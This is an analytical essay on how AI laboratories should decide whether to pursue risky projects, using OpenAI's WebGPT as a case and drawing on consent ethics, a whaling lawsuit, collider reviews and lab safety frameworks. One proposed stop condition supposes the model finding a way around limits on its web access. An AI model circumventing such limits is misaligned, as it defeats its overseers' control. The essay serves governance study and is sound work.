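Even an accurate calculation wouldn't show that a laboratory has the right to act on it, because the laboratory would be risking the lives of eight billion people, hardly any of whom have heard of the project.

The simplest version of this objection would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives to work imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who haven't agreed to it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw this as a difficulty for any theory based on rights. If killing someone violates their rights, it isn't clear how small the risk of killing them must be for imposing it to be acceptable.

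In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, with exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this condition, since the pedestrians it puts at risk also benefit from ambulances and delivery vans. A factory fails the condition when it poisons its neighbours to make cheaper goods for people elsewhere.

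A project that lowers extinction risk meets the second half of the condition fairly well, because extinction would kill everyone. If the project lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, it lowers each living person's risk of dying that way by the same amount, so nobody is in the position of the factory's neighbours.

This changes if the project passes only because AI might cure diseases sooner. In the original three-day example, counting those cures was enough to justify the project for people now alive, but only on average. The project reduces the chance of death by about 34 in 100,000 for somebody with a 5% chance of dying each year, but increases it by about 2.5 in 100,000 for somebody with a 0.1% chance. The old and ill would benefit from a project that puts the young and healthy at greater risk, and the young and healthy could reasonably object that nobody had asked for their consent.

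Consent also matters when people doubt the calculation. A surgeon may not operate on an adult who refuses, even if the surgeon is right that the operation would improve the patient's chances. But a developer cannot ask eight billion people for consent as a surgeon can ask a patient, and if each of them had a veto, no project would go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes reverse the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides rather than the most optimistic. In practice, consent has to mean permission from some institution that can reasonably claim to speak for the people at risk.

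### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith accepts the objection about consent but still went to work for a frontier AI company. He left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in late 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values its model Claude should have. Forethought, a research organisation, says in its profile *Joe Carlsmith* that he works on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets these out.

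He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he says, nobody would let any of the companies now trying to build superintelligence continue, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

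Even so, he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A company with the most advanced models can study them, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and lobby for regulation. He thinks this outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the race between laboratories, although he is less sure than he would like to be. The industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. He sees two weaknesses in this comparison: without Anthropic, its staff would be doing something else, and gathering so many safety researchers in one place may itself do harm.

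Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, and that the only acceptable reason to try to build it is that somebody else will otherwise. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

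One commenter wrote that the post reads like a complete case against working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith would do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same arguments differently. A third asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out, and whether investors would replace a chief executive who tried. Carlsmith names no specific conditions for dropping out, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when Anthropic should do so.

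Carlsmith can consistently think that governments should stop every company from doing this and that, until they do, one company's presence makes things better. But his belief about consent then influences which laws he supports and has little effect on where he works. Any laboratory that thought itself more careful than its rivals could make the same argument, and most of them probably do think so. Carlsmith recognises that a salary and shares could distort his judgement, and he plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.

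### Three rules for the same projects

The research lead could draw different rules from these objections. One is to approve any project with a positive expected value. Another is to approve only projects that clear a safety margin, a milder form of what Conjecture wants. A third is to require an outsider's agreement as well.

Suppose a laboratory considers equal numbers of harmful projects, which would raise extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, and good ones, which would lower it by the same amount. Its estimates of their benefit have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in 100,000. The safety margin is also 1 in 100,000. The outside reviewer is as accurate as the laboratory, makes independent errors, and agrees whenever their own estimate of the benefit is positive. The optimistic laboratory in the table is the same except that it overestimates every project's benefit by 1 in 100,000.

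| Laboratory | Rule | Harmful projects approved | Good projects rejected | Expected lives saved per project considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Positive expected value | 16% | 16% | 27,000 |
| Unbiased | Safety margin | 2% | 50% | 19,000 |
| Unbiased | Outside agreement | 3% | 29% | 27,000 |
| Optimistic | Positive expected value | 50% | 2% | 19,000 |
| Optimistic | Safety margin | 16% | 16% | 27,000 |
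| Optimistic | Outside agreement | 8% | 18% | 30,000 |

For an unbiased laboratory, a favourable calculation is enough. The safety margin stops most of the harmful projects but also rejects half the good ones, and the reviewer prevents exactly as much good as harm. For the optimistic laboratory, the simple rule lets through half the harmful projects, and both stricter rules do better. Most laboratories have a lot to gain from their own projects, so the optimistic case in the second half of the table is probably closer to reality.

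A margin works well only if it is about as large as the bias, and a laboratory that knew its own bias could just subtract it. If the margin were 3 in 100,000, which might be nearer to an overwhelming case, the optimistic laboratory would reject 84% of good projects and the unbiased one 98%. Outside agreement is less sensitive to how biased the laboratory is, but it requires a reviewer who makes their own estimates. A reviewer who relies on the laboratory's figures will repeat its mistakes, and the result will be much the same as having no reviewer. If five reviewers each had a veto, even the unbiased laboratory would have to abandon 65% of its good projects.

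The version of WebGPT that lowered extinction risk by 0.9 in 100,000 would pass the first rule and narrowly fail the second. The alternative that used saved web pages lowered the risk by 2.3 in 100,000 and would pass both. Under the third rule, live browsing would probably have gone ahead if Christiano had reviewed it but not if Habryka had, because the two disagreed so widely about acceleration. The choice of reviewer could therefore matter more than anything in the laboratory's own calculation.

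A reviewer chosen by the laboratory can improve its estimates but can't give permission on behalf of the public. A government regulator has a better claim to do that, at least for its own citizens. But the project would affect people in every country, and the government that views it most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that leaving such decisions to national law recreates the unilateralist's curse between nations.

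## Doing the analysis while the project can still be stopped

A careful estimate, a safety margin and an outside reviewer achieve little if they come after the laboratory has committed to the project. The team needs a pre-commitment analysis, meaning one that it completes while the laboratory can still cancel the project and that could lead the laboratory to do so.

### Wentworth's test

In the argument over WebGPT, Wentworth's test was whether the team had actually considered if the project would, on net, lower the chance of extinction, and whether they could plausibly have concluded that it wouldn't and dropped the project.

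A team would fail the first part if it worked out what WebGPT might teach people about supervision but never asked how much sooner dangerous AI might arrive because of it. This could happen even if everyone on the team cared about safety. When Hilton explained in the discussion why he had worked on WebGPT, Wentworth replied that his explanation addressed neither part.

A company that did an excellent analysis after promising the system to a customer would still fail the second part.

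Passing the test is evidence of good faith, but a project that passes can still be a bad one. Wentworth said he would stop accusing people of lip service if they honestly thought RLHF made extinction less likely and worked on it for that reason, though he would still think their strategy stupid. He withdrew that accusation about WebGPT after Christiano described early conversations with the team.

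Past pauses and cancellations are the best evidence on the second part. Suppose an honest process would turn down one proposal in five. The chance that it would approve 20 in a row is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%,

so if a laboratory has written 20 analyses and never refused a project, its analyses are probably not deciding anything. This inference is weaker if researchers drop doubtful ideas before anyone writes them up. A laboratory that wants credit for those decisions should keep the abandoned drafts.

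### Why later reasons are not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, explained in 2007 why the order matters. In his essay *The Bottom Line*, two sealed boxes are up for auction and one contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to hold the diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with only the signs that favour box B.

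Once the arguer has written the conclusion at the bottom of the page, no argument added above it can make it more likely to be true. The conclusion depends only on who paid more, so a reader can learn nothing else from it. A curious person might instead list the signs on both boxes first and then write that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. That figure is evidence about the boxes, because different signs would have led to a different figure.

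The same is true of a favourable analysis of an AI project. Suppose half of all proposed projects are good, and an honest analysis favours 84% of the good ones and 16% of the bad ones. A favourable result then raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to 84%. If the laboratory decided first and would have produced a favourable document anyway, the chance stays at 50%, however long the document is. A reader who thought, before seeing the result, that there was a 70% chance the decision came first should put the chance that the project is good at about 56%.

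Statements in a late analysis can still be useful evidence, just as the blue stamp is still a sign of a diamond when a paid advocate points it out. Yudkowsky meant the essay mainly as a warning about one's own thinking, and he cautioned against using it to dismiss any conclusion one dislikes. Hilton published his fullest case for truthful language models after WebGPT existed, so that case can't show why the team went ahead. But its arguments may be right, and readers can check them one at a time. The main danger is that the author of such a case has left out evidence against it, and Hilton reduced that danger by discussing several objections.

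Few teams are as cynical as the clever arguer. One reader of the essay suggested that people often start with a tentative conclusion and then adjust it. Someone who starts at 65 when the unbiased answer is 45 may end at 55, which is closer but still wrong. This is probably the more common failure, because a research team usually starts by hoping that its idea is good.

Another reader asked how to tell whether an author had written the conclusion first. Someone suggested in reply checking the author's past accuracy and any incentive to be biased, and looking at a sample of the evidence to see whether it was selective.

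In the WebGPT discussion, Thomas Kwa proposed asking people at OpenAI more specific questions. How many hours did they spend on the cost-benefit analysis? Who was in charge of it? Under which models of the world would the work be good, and under which would it be bad? (A model here means a picture of how AI development will go.)

The number of hours spent is useful mainly when it is close to zero, since a team can spend weeks polishing a justification. Asking who was in charge shows whether the analysis was anybody's job. The question about models seems the hardest to answer without having done the analysis. Anyone who has seriously considered whether WebGPT would do harm should be able to describe a plausible world in which it does, perhaps one where it leads investors to expect large profits from browsing assistants.

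### A promise to hunt whales

American courts have had to decide how late in a project an analysis can come. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. It doesn't forbid harmful actions, so the study protects the environment only if it can still influence the decision.

In 1995 the Makah, a tribe in Washington state, asked the government to help them get permission from the International Whaling Commission to hunt up to five gray whales a year. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to request a quota for them, before it had studied the environmental effects. It agreed to study them only after a lawyer for the hunt's opponents complained in June 1997. On 13 October NOAA signed a second, very similar agreement. Four days later it published its final study,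 which found no significant impact, and the commission met the next day.

The opponents sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. Judge Stephen Trott (2000) held for the majority in *Metcalf v. Daley* that the study came too late because NOAA had passed the "point of commitment" when it signed the first agreement and began to carry it out. Nobody had harpooned a whale by then, and the commission could still have refused the request. But if NOAA had later found that the hunt would do serious harm, it might have had to break its contract with the tribe.

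Trott thought this commitment had very likely slanted the study. The study said the government was still deciding whether to support the tribe, when it had already promised to. It also said that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would probably cause a difficult controversy with the tribe. NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the study's findings.

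He compared the case with an earlier one in which the Forest Service wanted to build a road for loggers and study the effects of the logging afterwards. Once the road existed, logging would look like a better idea than if the agency had considered the road and the logging together. An AI laboratory creates the same bias when it hires a team and reserves computers for a project before deciding whether to do it.

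Trott allowed an agency to prefer a course of action before it finishes its study, provided that it hasn't committed itself. By the same standard, a research lead can badly want a project to go ahead and still pass Wentworth's test.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He wrote that the officials of course knew what answer they wanted, or they would not have gone to the trouble of a study. He thought judges should read the study and look for errors, and the majority had identified none. He warned that if courts punished agencies for recording their preferences, officials would express them through "winks and nods" and choose authors they trusted to reach the conclusion they wanted. He also argued that the agreement was reversible, because NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt. The study and its attachments ran to about 200 pages, and he compared doing that much work before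 the commission had approved a hunt to booking a wedding hall before getting engaged.

Kleinfeld was right that an early study can be wasted and that a tidy record can hide a decision. But a court that reads only the finished text may not notice evidence that nobody looked for. The court told NOAA to start again, and a new assessment also found no significant impact. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, concluded that substantial questions remained. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002) reports that the judges faulted the assessment for not adequately determining how the hunt would affect the local whales or what precedent it could set elsewhere. This time the court judged the assessment by its contents, as Kleinfeld had wanted. Starting again had not been enough to make the new study adequate, so a laboratory should check both when an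 analysis was written and what is in it.

### The law since 2025

A case like *Metcalf* would probably be harder to win today. Trott relied partly on regulations that required agencies to begin their studies at the earliest possible time. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of all these regulations, effective 8 January 2026. Agencies now decide for themselves how to apply the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains.

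Part of the legal basis for his ruling is older than those regulations. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) quotes a congressional report on the original law, which lists "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" among the things a study must cover. But that requirement alone doesn't oblige an agency to finish the study before it commits the resources. The court took that deadline from its reading of the regulations.

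Judges have also become more deferential. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that courts must give agencies substantial deference in these cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). A court does not always have to suspend a project's approval while an inadequate study is corrected, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes. Agencies had a 92% success rate in 13 later decisions, according to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals. ACOEL, an organisation of environmental lawyers, quotes another appeals court as writing that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". The court that decided *Metcalf* has also rejected a narrow reading of the Supreme Court's ruling.

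These changes affect how closely judges check an agency's work, but they don't make a late study more informative. They also show that even a legal duty to do an honest analysis is worth less when outsiders can't enforce it.

The Supreme Court's decision, which concerned a proposed railway in Utah, also limited what a study must include. The justices held that the government didn't have to consider the effects of separate projects at either end of the line. An AI laboratory that followed this rule would leave out what rivals and investors do after seeing its system. That would remove nearly all the acceleration from the calculation, along with most of the harm that Habryka feared from WebGPT. The 2002 whaling decision is a better model for a laboratory, because the judges wanted to know what the hunt would encourage others to do.

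### Colliders that were already built

Physicists have reviewed projects for extinction risk. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), in New York state, smashed the nuclei of heavy atoms together until February 2026. In 1999, when it was nearly finished, the director of its laboratory asked four physicists to examine fears that it might destroy the Earth. One fear was that it would make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

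The physicists thought that theory alone ruled this out. They also had evidence, because fast-moving nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A separate group used similar evidence to argue that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, did not claim that the collider was dangerous. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, published in 2004, he objected to how easily people had found such limits reassuring. With about six billion people alive at the time, the second group's limit allowed for as many as

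(2 ÷ 100,000,000) × 6 billion = 120

expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the first group's report allowed for 60,000. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

He also objected to the order of events. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk first, do the research well before any experiment that might be dangerous, and include experts with no stake in the experiment. By the time of the 1999 review, the government had already paid for most of the collider. The main safety report on the Large Hadron Collider came out in 2008, a few months before that machine started, and most of its authors worked at CERN, which built it.

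The physicists were probably right, and their arguments don't depend on who employed them. But it is hard to imagine either laboratory scrapping a finished collider because a committee had found a one-in-a-million risk. An AI laboratory also has weaker evidence. The physicists could point to similar collisions that had occurred in nature without destroying us, but there is no such natural record for projects like WebGPT.

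### What forecasts of ordinary projects get wrong

Public works better show how much people misjudge their own projects, because the actual costs and passenger numbers eventually become known. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester compared forecasts with results for more than 2,000 public investments. Costs were usually higher than forecast and benefits were usually lower, whereas forecasts that were merely inaccurate would have erred in both directions about equally.

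For railways, costs averaged about 40% more than forecast, and benefits about a third less. Suppose planners expect a line to produce £1.40 of benefit for every £1 spent. With errors of that size, it would actually produce

(£1.40 × 0.67) ÷ 1.40 ≈ £0.67.

A project that looked comfortably worthwhile would lose a third of the money.

Some of this is the optimizer's curse, because governments tend to build the lines with the best forecasts. Planners also tend to be optimistic, and some have reasons to make a project look cheap until construction starts. Among other reforms, Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend using the record of similar projects to correct each forecast, having independent people audit it, and making forecasters bear some of the consequences when they are wrong.

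A laboratory can record the forecasts behind its estimates of extinction risk and check them later, even though it can't look up how much its past projects changed that risk. Before starting a browsing model, a team could write down when it expects the first rival to copy the model, how many people the project will need, and which safety team will use the results. If rivals had copied the laboratory's last ten systems in half the time it predicted, it would have good reason to raise its next estimate of acceleration. A team can start such a record with its next project, although the record will take years to become useful.

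### A procedure for projects like WebGPT

A laboratory could turn these lessons into a six-step procedure. The first version of the analysis could fit on two pages. Each step can go wrong in ways that show up in the paperwork.

| Step | How it fails | What the failure looks like on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the question: would this project lower extinction risk, and by more than the best alternative? | The team answers an easier question, such as whether the system is safe to run | Several pages on what the team will learn, and nothing on acceleration |
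| Write estimates for every input | The team adjusts its estimates until the total is favourable | One undated set of figures with a total just past break-even |
| Name the person who will decide | Everybody assumes that somebody else could stop the project | "We agreed to proceed", or the signature of someone who doesn't control the staff |
| Find a reviewer without a stake | The laboratory chooses someone who already agrees, or shows them only its own figures | The reviewer repeats the team's estimates and comments mainly on the wording |
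| List the findings that would stop the project | The conditions are too vague, or too extreme ever to occur | "Serious concerns", with no number or date, or a condition that someone loosened after seeing the results |
| Set the date of the last cheap exit | The laboratory makes promises before that date | A contract or launch plan that is older than the analysis |

Team members should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, and the laboratory should keep the first versions. If five people put the acceleration at 1, 2, 3, 10 and 40 days, the decision-maker needs to see that spread, which an agreed figure of three days would hide. The team should also record its answer to Kwa's question about models next to the estimates. In the earlier worked example, the project failed if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than 1.8 days, so the team would have to describe how that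 might happen.

Finding a suitable reviewer is hard because nearly everyone who knows enough to review such a project will have an opinion about it. Christiano would not have qualified to review WebGPT, because he had suggested the project. Habryka had no stake in OpenAI's success, but he already had strong views about the company's work. A laboratory could let a supporter and a critic each nominate a reviewer, and have both reviewers write estimates before seeing the team's. If the reviewers disagree only about acceleration, the laboratory can investigate that next.

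Stop conditions need to be events that people could recognise at the time. For WebGPT, the team could have written that it would stop if:

- references did not help raters catch more of the errors that the team had planted in answers
- a version that used saved web pages could teach nearly the same lesson
- the model found a way around the limits on its access to the web

The team could also have agreed to redo the whole analysis if anyone at OpenAI proposed turning the system into a product, since the estimate of acceleration would then be out of date. Without a rule like this, a project can pass review as a small experiment and then become something the review didn't cover.

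### Finding the last cheap exit

The value of an analysis depends heavily on when the decision-maker gets it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it will correctly find that a project raises extinction risk by 3 in 100,000. Before the laboratory has promised anything, the research lead is 90% likely to cancel the project in response. After the laboratory has announced the system and signed up customers, the figure is 20%. The early analysis prevents

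20% × (3 ÷ 100,000) × 8 billion × 90% ≈ 43,000

deaths in expectation. The late one prevents about 9,600, although every page of it may be identical.

A team can find the last point at which a project is still easy to cancel by listing its coming commitments in order and asking how hard it would be to cancel after each one. Money already spent should not affect the answer, since the laboratory can't get it back either way, but in practice it does, because people dislike admitting that they wasted it. The whaling case suggests looking for promises as well as spending, because NOAA had committed itself by signing an agreement. A laboratory can often postpone this point by making its promises conditional, for example by telling a partner that it will deliver the system only if the review approves it.

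A project can have more than one point at which to stop, because different harms happen at different times. Direct harm can begin as soon as a model starts training. Most of the acceleration that people feared from WebGPT would have come later, after OpenAI published the work and others copied it. The team could therefore have trained the system, learned what it could about references, and then decided separately whether to publish. Stopping before publication is less reliable than stopping before training, because researchers want to publish their work and news of a successful system can leak.

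Kleinfeld's complaint about wasted effort also applies to AI. Most research ideas never become projects, and a laboratory that demanded a long report on each one would get bad reports. It makes more sense to spend an hour on a new idea, a week or two before assigning staff and computers, and longer if the result is close to break-even. The team should update the analysis at each point where the project could be stopped, and keep the old versions so that a reviewer can see what changed.

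### What laboratories' rules require

The leading AI laboratories now have written rules for dealing with dangerous models. These cover some of the six steps, but none of the main rules requires a research team to show, before starting a project, that the project would lower extinction risk.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests whether its models could help people cause severe harm with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or could greatly speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI has thus named its decision-makers and written down in advance some findings that should delay a release. Axios reported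 in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these details may change.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Its third version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. For some levels that concern AI research, it also reviews a safety case before using a model widely inside the company.

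Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under this third version, it publishes plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

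WebGPT would probably have passed under all three sets of rules. Even Habryka thought running it was safe. He was worried about its effect on other people, which a laboratory can't measure by testing the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind watch for one kind of acceleration, in which a model does AI research itself, but their capability levels don't cover a weak model that attracts investors or gives rivals an idea.

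The rules contain some counterfactual reasoning. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's new position on pausing is similarly based on the idea that stopping achieves less if a competitor carries on. Both companies use this reasoning to decide when they may be less strict. The same reasoning could also show that a project should not go ahead even though its model is harmless, but the rules don't require anyone to check for this.

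OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the idea of a safety case to training. This is better than waiting until release, because a model can do harm before then, and a company that has already paid to train one will be reluctant to leave it unused. A negative conclusion could still stop the run if people finish the case before the laboratory reserves the computers and plans a launch. If they write it afterwards, they will be in the same position as the officials who studied the whale hunt.

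Even a timely safety case doesn't settle Wentworth's question, because a training run can be acceptably safe and still raise extinction risk by bringing dangerous AI closer. Conversely, researchers might learn enough from a somewhat risky experiment to lower extinction risk overall. A laboratory could address both cases by requiring the two-page analysis whenever a team asks for staff or computers for a capability-adjacent project, and by letting the person who controls those resources refuse.

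## Whether better arguments would have stopped WebGPT

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI decided to train WebGPT comes from a few comments under Hilton's post, written about eight months after the paper came out. In them, Wentworth accused the company of never seriously asking whether its RLHF work did more harm than good, and Christiano answered from memory.

### The accusation and its withdrawal

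Hilton had quoted OpenAI's charter, which promises to try to build safe AGI, as a sign that the company was trying. Wentworth replied that Hilton seemed to confuse trying to do something with only claiming to try. Another commenter thought OpenAI's leaders were probably sincere but agreed that the charter proved little, because such promises are easy to make.

Wentworth made the charge mainly against RLHF. He said this work was very obviously not even aimed at solving any problem that could plausibly kill everyone, and that it was capabilities research presented as alignment.

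In a comment about the risks of browsing, Christiano said he believed WebGPT likely wouldn't have happened if anyone had produced more convincing arguments for serious harm. He said he hadn't made up his low estimate of the harm afterwards. Early on, when people on the WebGPT team were wondering whether the risks were significant, he had told them the answer was "badly overdetermined", apparently meaning that there were several separate reasons to think the risks were small.

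Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given Hilton feedback on a draft of the post, pressed Christiano on this, and Christiano's second account was more cautious. He said the discussions had been informal, and he couldn't remember which took place early on, shortly before the paper's release, or later. He thought a strong case that the project was harmful would have made it "less likely", partly because he would have discouraged it, but mostly because people on the team would have reached different conclusions themselves. He knew about OpenAI's decisions only indirectly, and he called all of this guesswork.

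A commenter asked Wentworth what would prove him wrong, and suggested Hilton's statement of his motives or Christiano's account of the early discussions. Wentworth's test had two parts: whether the team considered the net effect on extinction, and whether a "no" could have stopped the project. He rejected Hilton's statement because it addressed neither. He thought Christiano's account addressed both, said it falsified his position, and edited his original comment. The passage he quoted was from Christiano's first account, which did not include the later qualifications.

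Habryka changed his mind a little too. He was surprised to learn how much of the push for WebGPT came from people he knew and thought of as mainly concerned with safety. But he said he had better predicted what most people at OpenAI would do by assuming that they wanted to build cool capabilities, sometimes with a thin safety veneer.

### What Christiano's account leaves open

Christiano remembered the team asking whether the risks were significant, while Wentworth asked whether the project would lower extinction risk on balance. If the harm is close enough to zero, the two questions have the same answer, because almost any benefit outweighs it. Otherwise the answers can differ. In the original worked example, three days of acceleration added 8.2 in 100,000 to extinction risk. Many people would call that a weak case for harm, but the added risk was still larger than the benefit of 5 in 100,000.

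Christiano's account also puts the burden of proof on the critics, since the project goes ahead unless somebody makes a convincing case against it. Another commenter on Hilton's post thought it was highly negative that people similarly see no reason to hold back when they can't predict concretely how something will go badly. That commenter was responding to Hilton's admission in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the company had not predicted how much competition over language models GPT-3 would start, which Hilton thought would have been "challenging, but not impossible" to foresee. If OpenAI missed that, a few informal talks could easily have missed a good argument against WebGPT.

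Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, according to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, his later defence of his own work. The WebGPT paper came out that December. Any discussion he had shortly before its release could have affected whether OpenAI published the work, but not whether it trained the system.

Hilton's post gives Christiano some support on whether a "no" would have stopped the project. Hilton wrote that OpenAI's leaders controlled staff and resources but largely let researchers choose their research directions. If so, critics with a good argument only had to convince the people running WebGPT, including Hilton, who had asked readers to tell him if his whole direction was a mistake.

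The evidence about OpenAI's leaders is weaker. Hilton had expected them to change their minds about strategy if the evidence was clear enough. In May 2024, after leaving the company, he reviewed the post and said its points had been true when he wrote them, but he excluded two opinions from that judgement. One was that the leaders cared about reducing existential risk. The other was that their disagreements with critics were largely about facts, which included his expectation that they would respond to evidence. The leaders might therefore have continued a project they wanted for their own reasons, even if an argument against it had convinced its researchers.

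Christiano warned against generalising from WebGPT. He thought arguments were unusually likely to influence the decision to train it, partly because Hilton was involved. He feared that in other cases OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things despite quite good arguments against them. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said that plenty of safety-focused people had pushed back on decisions that sped up AI, and linked many departures to these disputes.

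### The rest of OpenAI's RLHF work

Wentworth's charge was against RLHF in general, but Christiano's account of the early talks covered only one project. The best evidence on the earlier work is *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), a post published five months later. In it, he says he first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He expected simple versions to run into serious trouble. He built one anyway because most machine-learning researchers thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong once it became practical.

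This is good evidence that Christiano sincerely thought the work would help, and Wentworth had said he would drop the charge of lip service if the belief was sincere. It is much weaker evidence on the two-part test, because Christiano's history doesn't describe any point when the team weighed the benefit against the harm and might have stopped. It does describe an idea that the team set aside because of a disappointing result. In mid-2017, Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on an older kind of language model, and the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

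People did argue about the harm from RLHF, though mostly after Christiano had finished this work. Habryka recalled two years of conversations, in roughly 2021 and 2022, in which he said that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He remembered Christiano answering that, if so, people focused on capabilities would already be working on RLHF. Habryka said he might be misremembering. If his memory is roughly right, people who could act on the case against RLHF heard it, considered it, and carried on because they thought it was wrong.

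Christiano's answer is somewhat persuasive, because companies look for ways to make money. But he assumes they had already noticed how useful RLHF would be, even though he says most researchers dismissed the basic approach as impractical until 2017.

### How much should the testimony count?

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Call the deliberation "real" if people on the team honestly asked whether WebGPT might do serious harm. Then

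P(real, given the testimony) = P(testimony if real) × P(real) ÷ P(testimony).

Suppose a doubter starts out 20% confident that the deliberation was real. Suppose also that someone in Christiano's position would give an account like his 80% of the time if it was real, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The doubter's confidence should rise to

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ [(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8)] = 50%.

Only the ratio between 80% and 20% matters. A doubter who begins at 20% should end up as follows.

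| How many times likelier the testimony is if the deliberation was real | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 36 | 90% |

OpenAI's charter belongs near the top of this table, because a company would publish much the same words whether or not it meant them. Christiano's testimony should count for more. He described particular conversations, admitted what he couldn't remember, and volunteered a damaging opinion of how OpenAI makes decisions, which someone who only wanted to protect the company would probably have left out. But he had suggested the project, and people tend to remember their past decisions as more careful than they were. A ratio of four seems reasonable, but 36 would be hard to defend without notes or emails from the time.

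Nobody else from OpenAI contradicted him, but their silence may be weak evidence. A commenter in the same thread worried that the non-disparagement agreements people had signed with the company could keep the best-informed critics quiet. Suppose there was a 50% chance that some insider would have spoken up if the deliberation was a sham. Silence would then raise a doubter's confidence that it was genuine from 50% to 67%. If the agreements cut the chance of someone speaking up to 10%, silence would raise that confidence only to about 53%.

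None of this bears on the second part of Wentworth's test, which is whether a real deliberation could have ended the project. If the doubter is now 50% confident that the deliberation was real, and puts the chance that a real one could have ended the project at 60%, the chance that WebGPT passes both parts is 30%. The testimony should hardly matter for OpenAI's other RLHF projects, since Christiano said that WebGPT was unusual. For those, a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would raise the doubter's confidence from 20% to about 24%.

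Wentworth was still right to withdraw the charge against WebGPT. He had accused people of bad faith, which nobody should do when there is only a 50% chance that the accusation is true. But "falsify" was too strong a word. The testimony gave him good reason to stop saying that the team never asked, and little reason to believe it had asked the right question.

### What a better argument would have needed to do

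For a better argument to stop WebGPT, somebody had to make it in time, the team had to believe it, and the team had to be able to act on it. Christiano's guess that the project likely wouldn't have happened covers only the last step. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a serious critic would have reached the team before training, a 10% chance of convincing them, and an 80% chance that they would then have stopped. The chance that argument would have stopped the project is

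0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4%,

even though Christiano's guess is generously right.

The 10% is low because Habryka argued at length in 2022 that WebGPT would speed up AI, make it harder to align and set a bad precedent, and Christiano still thought all of these effects were small. The team had asked for Christiano's opinion when deciding whether to build WebGPT, so an argument that could have stopped it in 2021 would probably have had to be better than the ones Habryka made a year later.

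Christiano said a strong argument could have worked through his own advice, the conclusions of individual team members, or discussions within the team. If each had an independent 40% chance of succeeding, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. But the chances weren't independent, because he was advising the team. If he had overlooked a serious danger and told the team members that the risks were small, they would have been more likely to overlook it too.

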